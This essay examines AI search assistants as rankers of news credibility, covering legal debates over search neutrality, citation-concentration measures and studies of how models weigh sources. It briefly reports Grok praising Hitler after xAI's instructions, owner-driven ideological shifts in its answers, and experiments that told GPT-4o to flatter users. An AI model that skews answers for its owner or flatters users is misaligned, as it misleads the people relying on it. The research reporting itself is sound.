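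An owner might also skew the answers on purpose. Roper thinks that the people who control language models have less interest in speaking truth to power than the average media company. Williams replies that Musk has already tried this and largely failed. In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to assume that the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and the company had to apologise and reverse the changes. Hvylya reports that Williams also says Grok's fact-checks still roughly match those of professionals when it can search the web, and that Grokipedia, Musk's alternative to Wikipedia, is "generally pretty reliable". Williams argues that Musk can post falsehoods to his admirers with few consequences, but a chatbot that did the same would lose users. He allows that this may be temporary.

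The reply works well against crude propaganda, but tests by the New York Times suggest that it works less well against a moderate tilt. FlowingData reports that by 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions in an ideology survey, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, so xAI's control was far from complete. But the scandal was about Hitler rather than these shifts. A slight preference for friendlier think tanks on tax questions would have embarrassed nobody, and the law firms would have kept paying.

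## Three views on who should check the rankers

If an AI company did tilt its assistant slightly towards think tanks friendlier to it, someone would have to notice and be able to correct it. Some scholars would leave this to the company's customers and rivals, while others want a public authority to inspect the rankings. Under a third proposal, independent services chosen by users would do the ranking instead of the company. Most of these scholars were writing about search engines or social media, and not all of their arguments apply to a system that writes its own answers.

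### Rankings as opinions

The fullest case for leaving rankers alone is a paper that Google commissioned when competitors were accusing it of ranking its own services above theirs. *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (Volokh and Falk, 2012) argues that the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech fully protects a search engine's choice and ordering of results. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, said in a blog post of the same title that he wrote the paper as an advocate rather than a disinterested academic.

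A search engine has to put some pages first, just as a newspaper editor has to choose which wire stories go on the front page and a guidebook writer has to choose which museums to mention. Google's engineers decided, for example, that a page with many links from other sites was probably valuable. A computer applies that judgement to billions of pages, but people made it. On this view, a ranking is an opinion about what the user will find useful, and the state should not correct opinions, even unfair ones.

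American courts had already moved far toward this view. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticised them. In *Hurley* (1995), it let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a group, even though other people had made the floats. Volokh and Falk compare search results to such a parade because a search engine also arranges other people's material. Two lower courts had applied similar reasoning to search engines. In 2003, one held that Google's rankings were constitutionally protected opinions, and in 2007 the other refused to order Google and Microsoft to list a man's website prominently.

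The most awkward precedent for Volokh and Falk is *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), which concerned a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. The Supreme Court was more lenient towards that law because a cable operator controlled the only wire into most homes and could easily cut off a channel. Volokh and Falk reply that a search engine has no such power, because anyone who dislikes Google's results can go to Bing with one click. They expect users to switch if the results become unreliable.

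Eric Goldman, another law professor, thinks critics should first show that a problem exists. In *Bracha Responds re. Search Engine Regulation* (2007), he complains that they had little evidence of search engines suppressing particular websites for bad reasons, and might be attacking "a non-existent practice". He also suggests replacing "search engine" with "newspaper editor" in their arguments to see whether anything changes. Readers don't know how editors choose front-page stories either, but few people want a government commission to investigate.

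James Grimmelmann's objection would apply even if someone proved abuse. *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* is his critique of the idea that the law should make search engines treat websites even-handedly. He points out that search always involves guessing what different people want, but a regulator needs an objective standard to tell a biased ranking from a good one. He thinks the usual arguments for neutrality either avoid this problem or impose a standard that users would not have chosen. People use a search engine largely to avoid websites they don't want to see. If the law gave those websites a claim to a better position, he predicts that users would get results that are "spammier, more confusing, and less diverse".

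In *Speech Engines*, Grimmelmann calls search engines advisers that help users reach their own goals. He says that the rival theories, which treat search engines as editors or as neutral conduits, both cast users as a passive audience. The adviser comparison also fits AI assistants fairly well. It leaves room for some regulation, because a client can reasonably object to advice that secretly serves the adviser, even though the adviser is entitled to hold opinions.

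### Whether an AI answer is anyone's speech

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large social media companies could remove, demote or label posts. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were constitutional. But Justice Elena Kagan, as quoted in Reason magazine, wrote for the majority that platforms that select and order posts do what publishers and editors have always done, and that this principle also holds online.

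The extent of that protection is disputed. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, reads the opinion as covering platforms only when they enforce their own content guidelines. The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to what users do online and apply no content standards of the platform's own. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Gives Ominous Forecast for State Laws Regulating Social Media* reports that Justice Samuel Alito would also have required a compilation to make "some sort of collective point". Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove hateful posts and lets a language model decide which posts those are.

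AI search makes the puzzle harder because its answers look more like speech than a list of links does, yet nobody at the company chose the sentences. On EPIC's reading, a written policy of favouring reliable sources might count as an editorial standard, but a source preference that a model picked up in training and its makers never noticed probably would not. Law & Liberty's *What Happens if Data is Speech?* proposes giving algorithmic output more protection the more a human is involved in it, which would leave a largely automatic ranking with little. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

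A distinction in Volokh and Falk's paper may also count against AI companies. American courts have let people recover damages from the makers of faulty aeronautical charts, but a court refused to treat an encyclopedia of mushrooms the same way. Pilots simply apply a chart, whereas readers can weigh what a book says. Volokh and Falk group search results with the encyclopedia because people "read and evaluate at leisure and often with skepticism". A resident who asks whether the council approved the incinerator and opens none of the sources uses the answer more like a chart. If most people do the same, the legal comparison with an editor is weaker.

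### A public authority that can look inside

*Federal Search Commission?* (Bracha and Pasquale, 2008) makes the classic case for public supervision. It argues that the First Amendment allows some regulation of how search engines structure their results, and that neither the market nor better technology will prevent manipulation. Pasquale developed the argument that year in his testimony to Congress, *Internet Nondiscrimination Principles for Competition Policy Online* (Pasquale, 2008). He thought the United States would eventually need a search commission alongside the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone services.

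Market discipline works only if users have somewhere else to go and can tell when to leave. Pasquale doubts that either condition holds. A new search engine has to pay for an expensive algorithm, and perhaps for content licences, before it has any users. The established one improves with every search it handles. Its users are in the habit of using it and may have spent years training it on their preferences. An AI assistant that remembers its users would presumably be even harder to leave.

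Even with a dozen good alternatives, users might not know that they should switch search engines, as Introna and Nissenbaum had already argued. Pasquale describes search as a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer can hardly judge even after using it. Someone who searches for a particular shop will notice if it doesn't appear, but someone who searches for "net neutrality" has no fixed idea of what should come up, and the first few results may shape the opinions they use to judge the rest. Pasquale also imagines that Google, after buying YouTube, gives YouTube's videos a higher authority score than those on rival sites. Users couldn't tell from the results whether this was an honest judgement about a popular site or a favour to a subsidiary.

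Oren Bracha gives the same answer to Goldman's demand for evidence. In the exchange that Goldman published, Bracha concedes that the signs of deliberate discrimination are "anecdotal at best", but says that outsiders cannot know more because search engines keep their methods secret. Website owners cannot seek redress until they realise that they have been wronged and work out who did it. If courts dismiss every complaint on the ground that a ranking is an opinion, no company will ever have to show how it produced its rankings. Bracha therefore wants someone to have the power to inspect those methods before anyone decides what to do about manipulation.

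Bracha also disputes the newspaper comparison because search was more concentrated than the press, and because search companies called themselves conduits when they wanted immunity for other people's content but media outlets when someone challenged their rankings. Goldman disagreed about concentration and predicted that people would soon see search engines as active mediators. AI search seems to support that prediction, since a company whose system writes the answer can hardly claim to be a conduit. It may, however, have a stronger claim than before to be a speaker.

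Pasquale proposes "qualified transparency", in which at least some third parties may inspect a search engine's workings. He does not want the algorithms published, because website owners would exploit them. He would also let a business attach a note to search results that had unfairly obscured its trademark. That looks a lot like the right of reply that the Supreme Court struck down in *Tornillo*, so an American court might reject it. The Nation's *For a Public Search Engine* suggests avoiding the question of regulation by creating a search engine that is free of commercial pressure and open to public oversight.

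A supervisor of credibility could become a censor. Volokh and Falk warn that a government with power over the order of shopping results would have the same power over the results for "is global warming happening". In *The Future of Platform Power*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2021) raises a similar problem with the Fairness Doctrine, an old American rule that required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way. He asks whether a modern version would force the media to give balanced coverage to the false claim that the 2020 presidential election was stolen. Control of such a supervisor can also pass to people its founders don't trust. Fukuyama told ProMarket (2020) that his own group would have abandoned its plan for a digital agency if Donald Trump had won in 2020, as he did in 2024, because the agency might have done the president's bidding.

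Defenders of supervision can answer that inspecting a ranking is different from dictating one. An inspector could find out whether a company favours its own products, takes money for placement or breaks its published policy without deciding which sources are right. That would deal with Pasquale's YouTube example but do much less for the residents' campaign against the incinerator. To conclude that an assistant had given the campaign too little weight, the authority would need its own view of how reliable the campaign was compared with the council, which is itself part of the state. Grimmelmann's demand for a standard is hard to meet here, so supervision seems much better suited to conflicts of interest than to judgements of credibility.

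### Letting users choose the ranker

Fukuyama's alternative is middleware, independent software that users choose to rank or filter what a large platform delivers. He led the Stanford Working Group on Platform Scale, which proposed middleware in 2020 and compared the political power of the big platforms to a loaded weapon lying on a table. Two years before Elon Musk bought Twitter, Fukuyama told ProMarket that people who liked how Jack Dorsey, then the head of the company, moderated political posts should remember that a conservative media empire might buy it tomorrow.

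Fukuyama said that breaking Facebook and Google into a dozen companies would also solve the problem, but he thought this was politically and legally out of reach. Middleware would leave the companies whole but take away their control over what people see. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Keller (2021) says users could then choose, for example, a version of YouTube ranked by a racial justice group or a child-friendly Facebook curated by Disney. In *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) think much of the idea applies to search engines and perhaps soon to AI agents.

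In the strongest version of the proposal, the platform becomes a "dumb pipe" that supplies material, and the middleware company does all the ranking and presents the results. In the weakest, the platform keeps its own ranking and the middleware only adds labels, as NewsGuard's browser plug-in does with its credibility ratings for news sites. By July 2021 Fukuyama had concluded that only a light version was politically feasible.

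A light version of middleware, which adds labels, would do less for AI search than for social media. A label on a social media post helps because people can still read the post, but a label on the newspaper's page cannot restore council minutes that an AI search system has left out. Middleware would have to act earlier, for example by letting the resident pick a service run by librarians that told the assistant to prefer official records over reports about them. The AI company would still control how it trained the model, and probably how the model worded the answer.

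Daphne Keller, a lawyer who used to work for Google, likes middleware partly because she thinks it is compatible with the First Amendment, since the government would not tell anyone what to take down or promote. But Fukuyama expects that the law would still have to make platforms open their systems to middleware companies and share advertising revenue with them, and he wanted a specialised agency to work out the terms. Anyone who distrusts public supervision because governments change hands has some reason to worry about that agency too.

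Cost is another difficulty. Keller notes that Facebook employs tens of thousands of people to moderate content, which no small provider could match. Providers could share a database of basic facts about each item and make their own judgements, but the big platforms' assessments might spread along with the facts and bring back the "speech monoculture" that middleware was meant to end. Language models have since made it much cheaper to sort large amounts of text, but ten middleware companies that all used the same model could share its errors. In research that ProMarket describes, Madhavi Singh argues that the middleware market could itself become concentrated without rules to prevent it.

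The most common objection is that people will choose rankers that confirm their beliefs. Fukuyama told ProMarket that many people had raised this with his group, and he accepted that QAnon believers would probably get a QAnon filter. He does not think public policy should try to eliminate such conspiracy theories, since people have a right to say and hear them. He wants to stop large platforms from spreading them to tens of millions of people, and hopes middleware would confine them to "a very small dark corner of the internet".

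That answer may work for QAnon, but the problem extends beyond conspiracy theorists. If search is a credence good, so is a service that ranks sources. Users who can't tell whether an answer drew on the right sources can't easily tell which middleware company would choose better ones, so they are likely to go by what they can see, including whether the answers agree with them. Volokh and Falk's view has the same difficulty, because users who can leave a biased assistant can also leave an honest one. Williams and Matthews value AI systems partly for giving people who disagree much the same answer, and dispersal would lose some of that. Supporters of dispersal can fairly reply that a bias people have chosen, and can drop, is less dangerous than one that a single company gives to everybody.

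### Where the views part on the facts

Some of this disagreement is about values. A person who thinks that no government should ever have a say in which sources count as credible won't change their mind because of a study of citations. But each view also depends on factual claims, and the evidence could count for or against them:

- How concentrated are the rankings, and how far do readers follow them? Volokh and Falk assume sceptical readers with alternatives a click away. If that describes how people use AI answers, none of the remedies is urgent.
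- Do the rankings track reliability? The better they do, the more likely it is that a regulator or a user's favourite ranker would make them worse.
- Who can change them? Supervising the AI company would achieve little if publishers and public relations firms could move its rankings from outside.
- Does competition restrain rankers? Goldman could say in 2007 that nobody had shown much abuse. Search engines have a far longer record now.
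- Can any judge of credibility keep the public's acceptance? A public authority would need it from people on opposing political sides. A middleware company could survive with the trust of its own customers, but its ratings would then settle little between them and everyone else.
- Do audits, appeals or a larger number of rankers work in practice? An auditor may be testing a system that the company has changed by the time the report comes out, an appeal may succeed long after the council has voted, and extra rankers may add little if their errors are correlated.

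## How concentrated the rankings are and how far readers follow them

Volokh and Falk's case against regulating search rankings assumed that readers were sceptical and could switch to another search engine with one click. Since then, researchers have counted the outlets that AI search systems cite and studied whether readers check them. Their figures for concentration differ by a factor of ten or more, so comparing them requires knowing how each study counted.

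### Gini and HHI

The Gini index measures how unequally a system spreads its citations. Take two of the outlets it cites at random and note the gap between their citation counts. Average that gap over all possible draws, then divide by twice the average number of citations per outlet. With U outlets, xᵢ citations for outlet i and an average of x̄, the formula is:

G = (1 / 2U²x̄) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

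The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of each outlet's percentage share of citations. Competition authorities use the index to judge whether a few companies control a market. The HHI is 100², or 10,000, if one outlet gets every citation, and 10 × 10², or 1,000, if ten outlets get 10% each. Squaring gives large outlets much more weight than small ones. One outlet with 40% of the citations adds 1,600 points, while forty outlets with 1% each add 40 in total.

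The two indexes can move in opposite directions. If an assistant cites two newspapers 50 times each, the Gini index is 0 and the HHI is 5,000. If it also cites eight blogs once each, the Gini index rises to 0.73, because most outlets now get very few of the citations, while the HHI falls to about 4,290. A reader would hardly notice the change. The HHI is the better guide to how heavily an assistant depends on a few outlets, because the Gini index is sensitive to the number of outlets cited only once or twice.

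### News citations in 24,069 conversations

On AI Search Arena, a public testing platform, people ask a question, get answers from two AI search models and can say which is better. Yang analysed 24,069 of these conversations from March to May 2025, with answers from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations to 83,533 web domains. Yang identified 1,795 news outlets, which received only 9% of the citations. The percentages in this table are shares of each company's news citations.

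| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited news site | reuters.com, 22.8% | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | bbc.com, 3.2% |
| Share of the top 20 | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| News outlets cited at least once | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| HHI points from the top 20 | 798 | 63 | 49 |

The last row is the sum of the squared shares of the 20 outlets that Yang lists for each company. For OpenAI, Reuters contributes 520 points, the Associated Press 149, the Financial Times and Axios 94 together, and the other 16 outlets 35 together. Outlets below the top 20 add at most 13 points in total, because none has more than 0.4% of OpenAI's news citations. By the same reasoning, Google's full HHI is at most about 124, so OpenAI's news citations were at least six times as concentrated as Google's.

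Perplexity looks more concentrated than Google on the Gini index, although its top 20 outlets had a smaller share. Yang attributes this to the many outlets that Perplexity cited only once or twice, which have the same effect on the index as the eight blogs.

Yang also scored how similar the models' choices of outlet were, from 0 for two models with no outlets in common to 1 for two that spread their news citations across outlets in the same way. Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. Someone who switched from one OpenAI model to another would have seen much the same outlets, but someone who switched to Perplexity would have seen rather different ones. This is evidence against the critics' worst fear, that every assistant relies on the same two wire services. It doesn't rule out a milder version of that fear, because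 the citations were counted by domain, so a Reuters report republished on Yahoo counts as a citation of Yahoo.

The three companies' citations were similar in some ways. Yang classified outlets politically by which registered American voters shared their links on Twitter. Outlets popular mainly with Republicans received 0.3% to 1.2% of each company's news citations, compared with 14.5% to 26.3% for outlets popular mainly with Democrats. Most of the rest went to outlets in the middle. At all three companies, about 90% or more of the citations for which Yang had a quality score went to highly rated outlets.

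### One brand at a time in British news

IPPR's test of British news in October and November 2025 gave very different results. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the 100 queries, and the four tools answered with more than 2,500 links. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports the share of news links that went to each tool's most-linked brand. The BBC got 41% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in Perplexity, and the Guardian got 37% in Gemini and 27% in ChatGPT.

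The square of each of these shares is the lowest HHI the tool could have, however thinly it spread its other links. That minimum is 1,681 for Overviews, 1,369 for Gemini, 961 for Perplexity and 729 for ChatGPT. Gemini's minimum is more than ten times the maximum for Google's models in Yang's data.

In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated* (May 2026), the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, for each AI tool from its ten most-cited brands. All four tools were far more concentrated than any of the ways British people reached online news in 2017: direct visits, search engines, news aggregators and social media. Nielsen also mentions a French study by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch that found HHIs of around 2,000, the level at which he calls a market highly concentrated.

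The 2017 figures come from *Concentration of online news traffic and publishers' reliance on platform referrals* (Nielsen and Fletcher, 2022), which used software that recorded the sites people visited. Direct visits went mostly to a few big news sites, while visits through search engines, social media and aggregators were spread much more widely. A few platforms dominated people's attention online, yet they seemed to make the market for news less concentrated. AI tools would undo that benefit if the British results hold up.

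Nielsen warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because his 2017 figures track real users and the AI figures come from prompts that researchers submitted. A visit also differs from a citation, since someone who visits the BBC's site has opened a page, but a reader may never open a link in an AI answer. IPPR's method also gives every query the same weight, although people ask some questions far more often than others.

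The gap between Yang and IPPR has a lot to do with who asked the questions and what they asked about. Users of AI Search Arena asked about AI models, share prices, diets and which fictional character would win a fight. They also came from many countries, which helps explain why Indian, Chinese and Russian sites appear among the top 20. Pooling countries makes citations look less concentrated than they are for any one reader. Suppose an assistant has equal numbers of users in ten countries, and in each country gives 40% of its news citations to a different national favourite. Each favourite adds 1,600 points to its country's HHI. In the pooled data, each has 4% of citations, so the ten together add 160 points.

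Google's low score in Yang's data is therefore poor evidence that readers in any one country get varied news. OpenAI's high score is stronger evidence of concentration, since pooling countries can only lower the HHI relative to the average for the separate countries. But all the OpenAI models in the study were versions of GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

IPPR's figures are better evidence about what a British reader would have seen in late 2025, and they suggest that each tool had one dominant news brand. The exact shares are less certain, because Google produced an Overview for only 61 of the 100 queries and IPPR noted that the sources AI tools cite "can change overnight".

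### Canadian newspapers and little-known websites

In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) of McGill University looked for the same pattern in Canada by asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about 2,267 Canadian news stories. They turned web search off so that the answers had to come from training. When a model named an outlet as the source of a claim, it was usually one of a few national outlets. The public broadcaster CBC had 238 of the 761 mentions, the Globe and Mail had 93, and CBC's French-language sister Radio-Canada had 89. The Toronto Star had 10 and the Montreal Gazette had one.

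The five most-mentioned outlets alone contribute about 1,340 points to the HHI, but 95% of these mentions came from xAI's Grok, so the figure mostly measures one company's model. Claude rarely named a source for a claim, but when it could not answer, it often recommended outlets where the user might look. Claude made 71% of the 6,845 recommendations, which also went mainly to a few well-known national outlets. Bridgman and Owen suggest that AI models mention the outlets people already know and leave out smaller and paywalled ones that may do a lot of original reporting.

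A count of named outlets also misses most of the models' reliance on outlets. The models gave at least some correct information about 74% of the stories from before their training ended, but 92% of those answers named no source, and an HHI can't include unnamed sources.

Outside news, AI search seems to favour well-known sites less than ordinary search does. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Liu and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and recorded the ordinary results, the AI Overview and an answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The top source was one of the thousand most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI systems were also less likely to use government and educational sites. Xu and colleagues similarly found that the five most-cited sites had a much smaller share of the citations in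 Overviews than of the links on Google's first page.

Google's own sites were an exception. Overviews cited YouTube and google.com more often than ordinary search did, and Gemini also cited YouTube more. This looks like the favouritism Pasquale worried about, but citation counts can't prove it, since a video may be the best answer to some questions.

A system can cite obscure sites in general and still rely on one brand for news. Thousands of sources can adequately explain how to clean a pizza stone, far more than can answer a question about this week's vote in Parliament. Publishers' decisions to block AI companies may also contribute to both patterns. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, CNN and Reuters, all of which blocked Google's AI crawler. Without them, Gemini has to use more little-known sites, and a large outlet that stays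 available has fewer rivals.

The study also found that systems from the same company shared few sources. On average, 18% of the sources that appeared in either the ordinary results or the Overview appeared in both. For Overviews and Gemini, the figure was 11%. Some of this difference was due to chance, because repeating the same query also changed the sources. Two runs of an Overview had 66% of their sources in common, compared with 78% for ordinary search and 46% for Gemini. When Grossman and colleagues made a trivial edit to a question, such as changing "what is" to "what's", Overviews changed their sources more than ordinary search did, and answers with less similar sources also had less similar wording.

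This complicates Matthews's hope that chatbots will give everyone much the same picture. Two neighbours who ask Google about the incinerator on the same afternoon may see different sources. Google still has power over both answers because it can change the system that produces them.

### A few companies do most of the ranking

Calculating a proper HHI for rankers requires knowing how many answers each company's systems deliver. The companies' declared user numbers in the EU allow a crude substitute. If Google Search, ChatGPT and Bing were the only rankers there, and their shares were proportional to their user numbers, Google would have about 57%, ChatGPT 25% and Bing 18.5%, for an HHI of roughly 4,170.

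That is about double Nielsen's threshold for a highly concentrated market. The estimate is flawed because it leaves out smaller services, counts people twice if they use both Google and ChatGPT, and includes Google searches that produce no AI answer. Still, smaller services would together need about 31% of all users to bring it down to the threshold of 2,000. Including them would also make little difference if many belonged to companies already counted, as Gemini belongs to Google.

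Among standalone assistants, ChatGPT had a large lead in mid-2025. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 22% of people across six countries used it every week, while 34% used some generative AI tool, so about two in three weekly users used ChatGPT. The institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), as cited in Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026), found that 38% of people in nine countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% a year earlier.

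Google shows AI summaries to many people who never choose an AI tool. In the United States, 77% of adults say they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, according to the Pew Research Center survey report *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). Grossman and colleagues got an AI Overview for 51.5% of queries chosen to represent ordinary searches, a far higher share than Xu and colleagues found for trending queries, which Google seems to treat more cautiously.

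ChatGPT looks very small by other measures. Nielsen reports that in late 2025 Google sent about 6 billion visits to 2,576 publishers' sites, while ChatGPT sent 4.6 million and Perplexity sent 449,422. That is roughly 1,300 visits from Google for every one from ChatGPT. He also found that ChatGPT accounted for 1.47% of the time Americans spent online on desktop computers, though it was the only service launched in the 2020s to reach the top ten.

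The number of visits a ranker sends to a publisher is a reasonable measure of its value to that publisher, but a bad measure of its influence on readers. If an assistant's answer satisfies everyone, nobody clicks through to the publisher. Time online is also a poor measure of influence, because a reader can learn in a few seconds that the council has approved an incinerator.

Volokh and Falk were right that alternatives exist and differ. Grossman and colleagues compared the ordinary results of Google and Bing for 100 queries and found that they overlapped even less than Google's ordinary results did with those of its own AI systems. A reader who also tried a second company's service would probably see new sources.

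### What readers do with the sources

Readers don't seem to choose answers by their sources, since the quality and political leaning of the news outlets cited made no significant difference in Yang's comparisons. People preferred longer answers. They also preferred answers with more citations across the whole dataset, but that effect disappeared when both answers cited news.

This is weak evidence that users are indifferent to source quality. They rarely saw a poor source, and they were comparing chatbots on a testing site, where a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A person deciding whether to object to an incinerator might look more carefully.

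In an experiment by Li and Aral (2025), as Yang describes it, adding citations to an answer made people trust it more, whether or not the citations were valid or relevant. If people usually read AI answers this way, they are reassured by a link without checking the source. The market would then reward companies for displaying sources, but not much for choosing good ones.

Some readers never learn which outlet they are relying on. Bridgman and Owen asked four AI models, with web search on, general questions about 140 recent articles, as a member of the public might. Gemini linked to a Canadian news site in 69% of its answers, Claude in 66%, Grok in 45% and ChatGPT in 29%. But the models named the outlet that had published the article in only 1% to 16% of their answers. When the question mentioned the outlet and asked for sources, they named it 74% to 97% of the time. The researchers conclude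 that leaving the name out is a design choice.

People say they click through to sources more often than the records suggest. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42% of people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original source. But in the earlier finding on Google's AI summaries, people clicked a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits. The two figures describe different products and different people, and someone who clicks "often" may still ignore most links. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which examines the same survey as GIJN, also warns that people may describe themselves in surveys as more careful than they are.

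It also reports that 51% of chatbot users who click through want more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users are more likely to say they want to verify the news or find out about its source. At least some of them are the sceptical readers Volokh and Falk had in mind.

The wider public is even more sceptical. In the same survey, only 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. Press Gazette reports that in Britain just 6% trusted the chatbots' answers. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among everyone else, so the people who rely on these systems are much less wary than opinion polls about AI suggest. Using a chatbot may make people trust it, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them.

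Worldwide, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source. Press Gazette reports weekly use of 4% in Britain and 6% in the United States. The share is highest among the youngest people surveyed, at 17%. These figures exclude people who read AI summaries above their search results, so they understate how many people get news from AI.

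A third of survey respondents who get news from chatbots have asked one to judge how reliable a news source is. They make up roughly 3% of all respondents, and they have knowingly let a chatbot rank credibility for them. Such requests are more common in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and in places with low trust in news, such as Hungary and Romania. Where people have good reasons to distrust their newspapers, asking an outside system may well be sensible, but it also gives that system influence over which newspapers they believe.

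### Whether the answers change minds

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters taken just after the British general election of July 2024. About 32% of chatbot users had asked one about current affairs or politics, or up to 13% of all eligible voters. When people listed their sources of political information, only 9% included chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search.

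About 87% of the people who had used chatbots this way found them accurate, and 62% thought they were politically neutral. Almost half said a chatbot had influenced their perspective, but 60% felt it had not influenced how they intended to vote. People are not very good at judging what has influenced them, so the team, mostly from the British government's AI Security Institute, also ran experiments.

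In the main study, 1,147 people researched topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. They rated their agreement with true and false statements before and after. Research made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, about equally in both groups. The estimated effect of doing research was 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

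Luettgau and colleagues treat this as evidence that the two methods are equivalent, which goes a little too far. They had decided in advance that any difference smaller than 0.05 was negligible, but the uncertainty range around their estimate runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so the true difference could exceed 0.05 in either direction. The experiment does suggest that a large difference is unlikely, at least after a short session with the models of the time.

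In follow-up experiments, the team told GPT-4o to flatter users' existing views or to argue for one side. Neither instruction made a clear difference to what people came to believe. This gives some support to Williams and Matthews, but it doesn't establish how a year of flattery would affect people.

A chatbot's wording can affect readers' opinions even when all its facts are right. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read about two historical events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. Those who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries gave more liberal opinions about the events than those who read the Wikipedia entries, although nobody had asked GPT-4o to persuade anyone. The shift was small, from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, but the researchers think such effects could add up in people who use chatbots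 often.

The result depends partly on the comparison with Wikipedia, which has its own framing. Luettgau and colleagues found that doing research moved people slightly towards progressive views whether they used a chatbot or a search engine, so the leftward shift may not be specific to AI. But one company's model writes the summary for everyone who asks it, whereas people who search for themselves read accounts by many writers.

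Google's Overviews sometimes take a side as well as framing the debate. Grossman and colleagues asked 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the military should use robots. A third of the Overviews began with what amounted to a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers.

These experiments show that people learn from AI answers and that wording can move opinions a little. None of them tests whether an assistant can change what people believe by giving one source more weight than another. A direct test would give people answers from the same assistant and vary only the sources. Some residents would get an answer based mainly on the council's minutes, and others would get one based on the newspaper. Both answers would be accurate, equally long and worded with equal confidence. Another group would get the same answers without links, which would show how much the citations themselves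 contribute. The researchers would record who clicked, then ask a few weeks later what people believed about the incinerator and whether they had objected to the permit.

Settling the dispute over concentration requires a different kind of study. Researchers could repeat Nielsen and Fletcher's 2017 tracking with people who now use AI tools, analyze each country separately, and weight every citation by the number of people who saw it. They could also send the same people's questions to an ordinary search engine to see whether the assistant had narrowed their sources or only a few outlets had covered the story.

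## How models weigh sources and whether their judgements track reliability

Relying on a few AI systems to rank credibility is less dangerous if they give more weight to reliable sources. Researchers have tested whether they do by studying how language models respond when sources contradict each other, and by comparing models' ratings of news outlets with those of professional raters.

### When two sources disagree

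Suppose two web pages give different dates for the same meeting. A model may choose one because it came first, because it fits what the model learned in training, or because of who published it. To isolate the effect of the publisher, a team in Heidelberg invented both the facts and the sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, they gave 13 open models, which anyone can download and run, 7,440 pairs of tables about people, buildings and events that don't exist. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and were equally plausible. The model had to choose between answers A and B.

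The team then asked again with a source attached to each table. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals with common American names, and social media users with handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. The preference score is the change in an answer's probability once the sources appear:

score = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 40% when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute table A to a government agency and table B to a social media user, and the probability of A rises to 60%, a score of +20 points in favour of the agency. Subtracting the first figure removes any preference the model already had for A or B, and the team also ran every pair in both orders. The score measures how much the source names change the probability, which may not be enough to change the model's answer. A rise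 from 20% to 40% also scores +20, although B is still the more probable answer.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none. When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of them ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Other traits mattered less, though most models slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the subject. The resident's local newspaper would therefore get a slight preference for being local, but its small circulation would count against it.

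When the team added the option "Can't be answered", most models still picked one of the two tables in most cases, although neither table had the information needed to settle the question.

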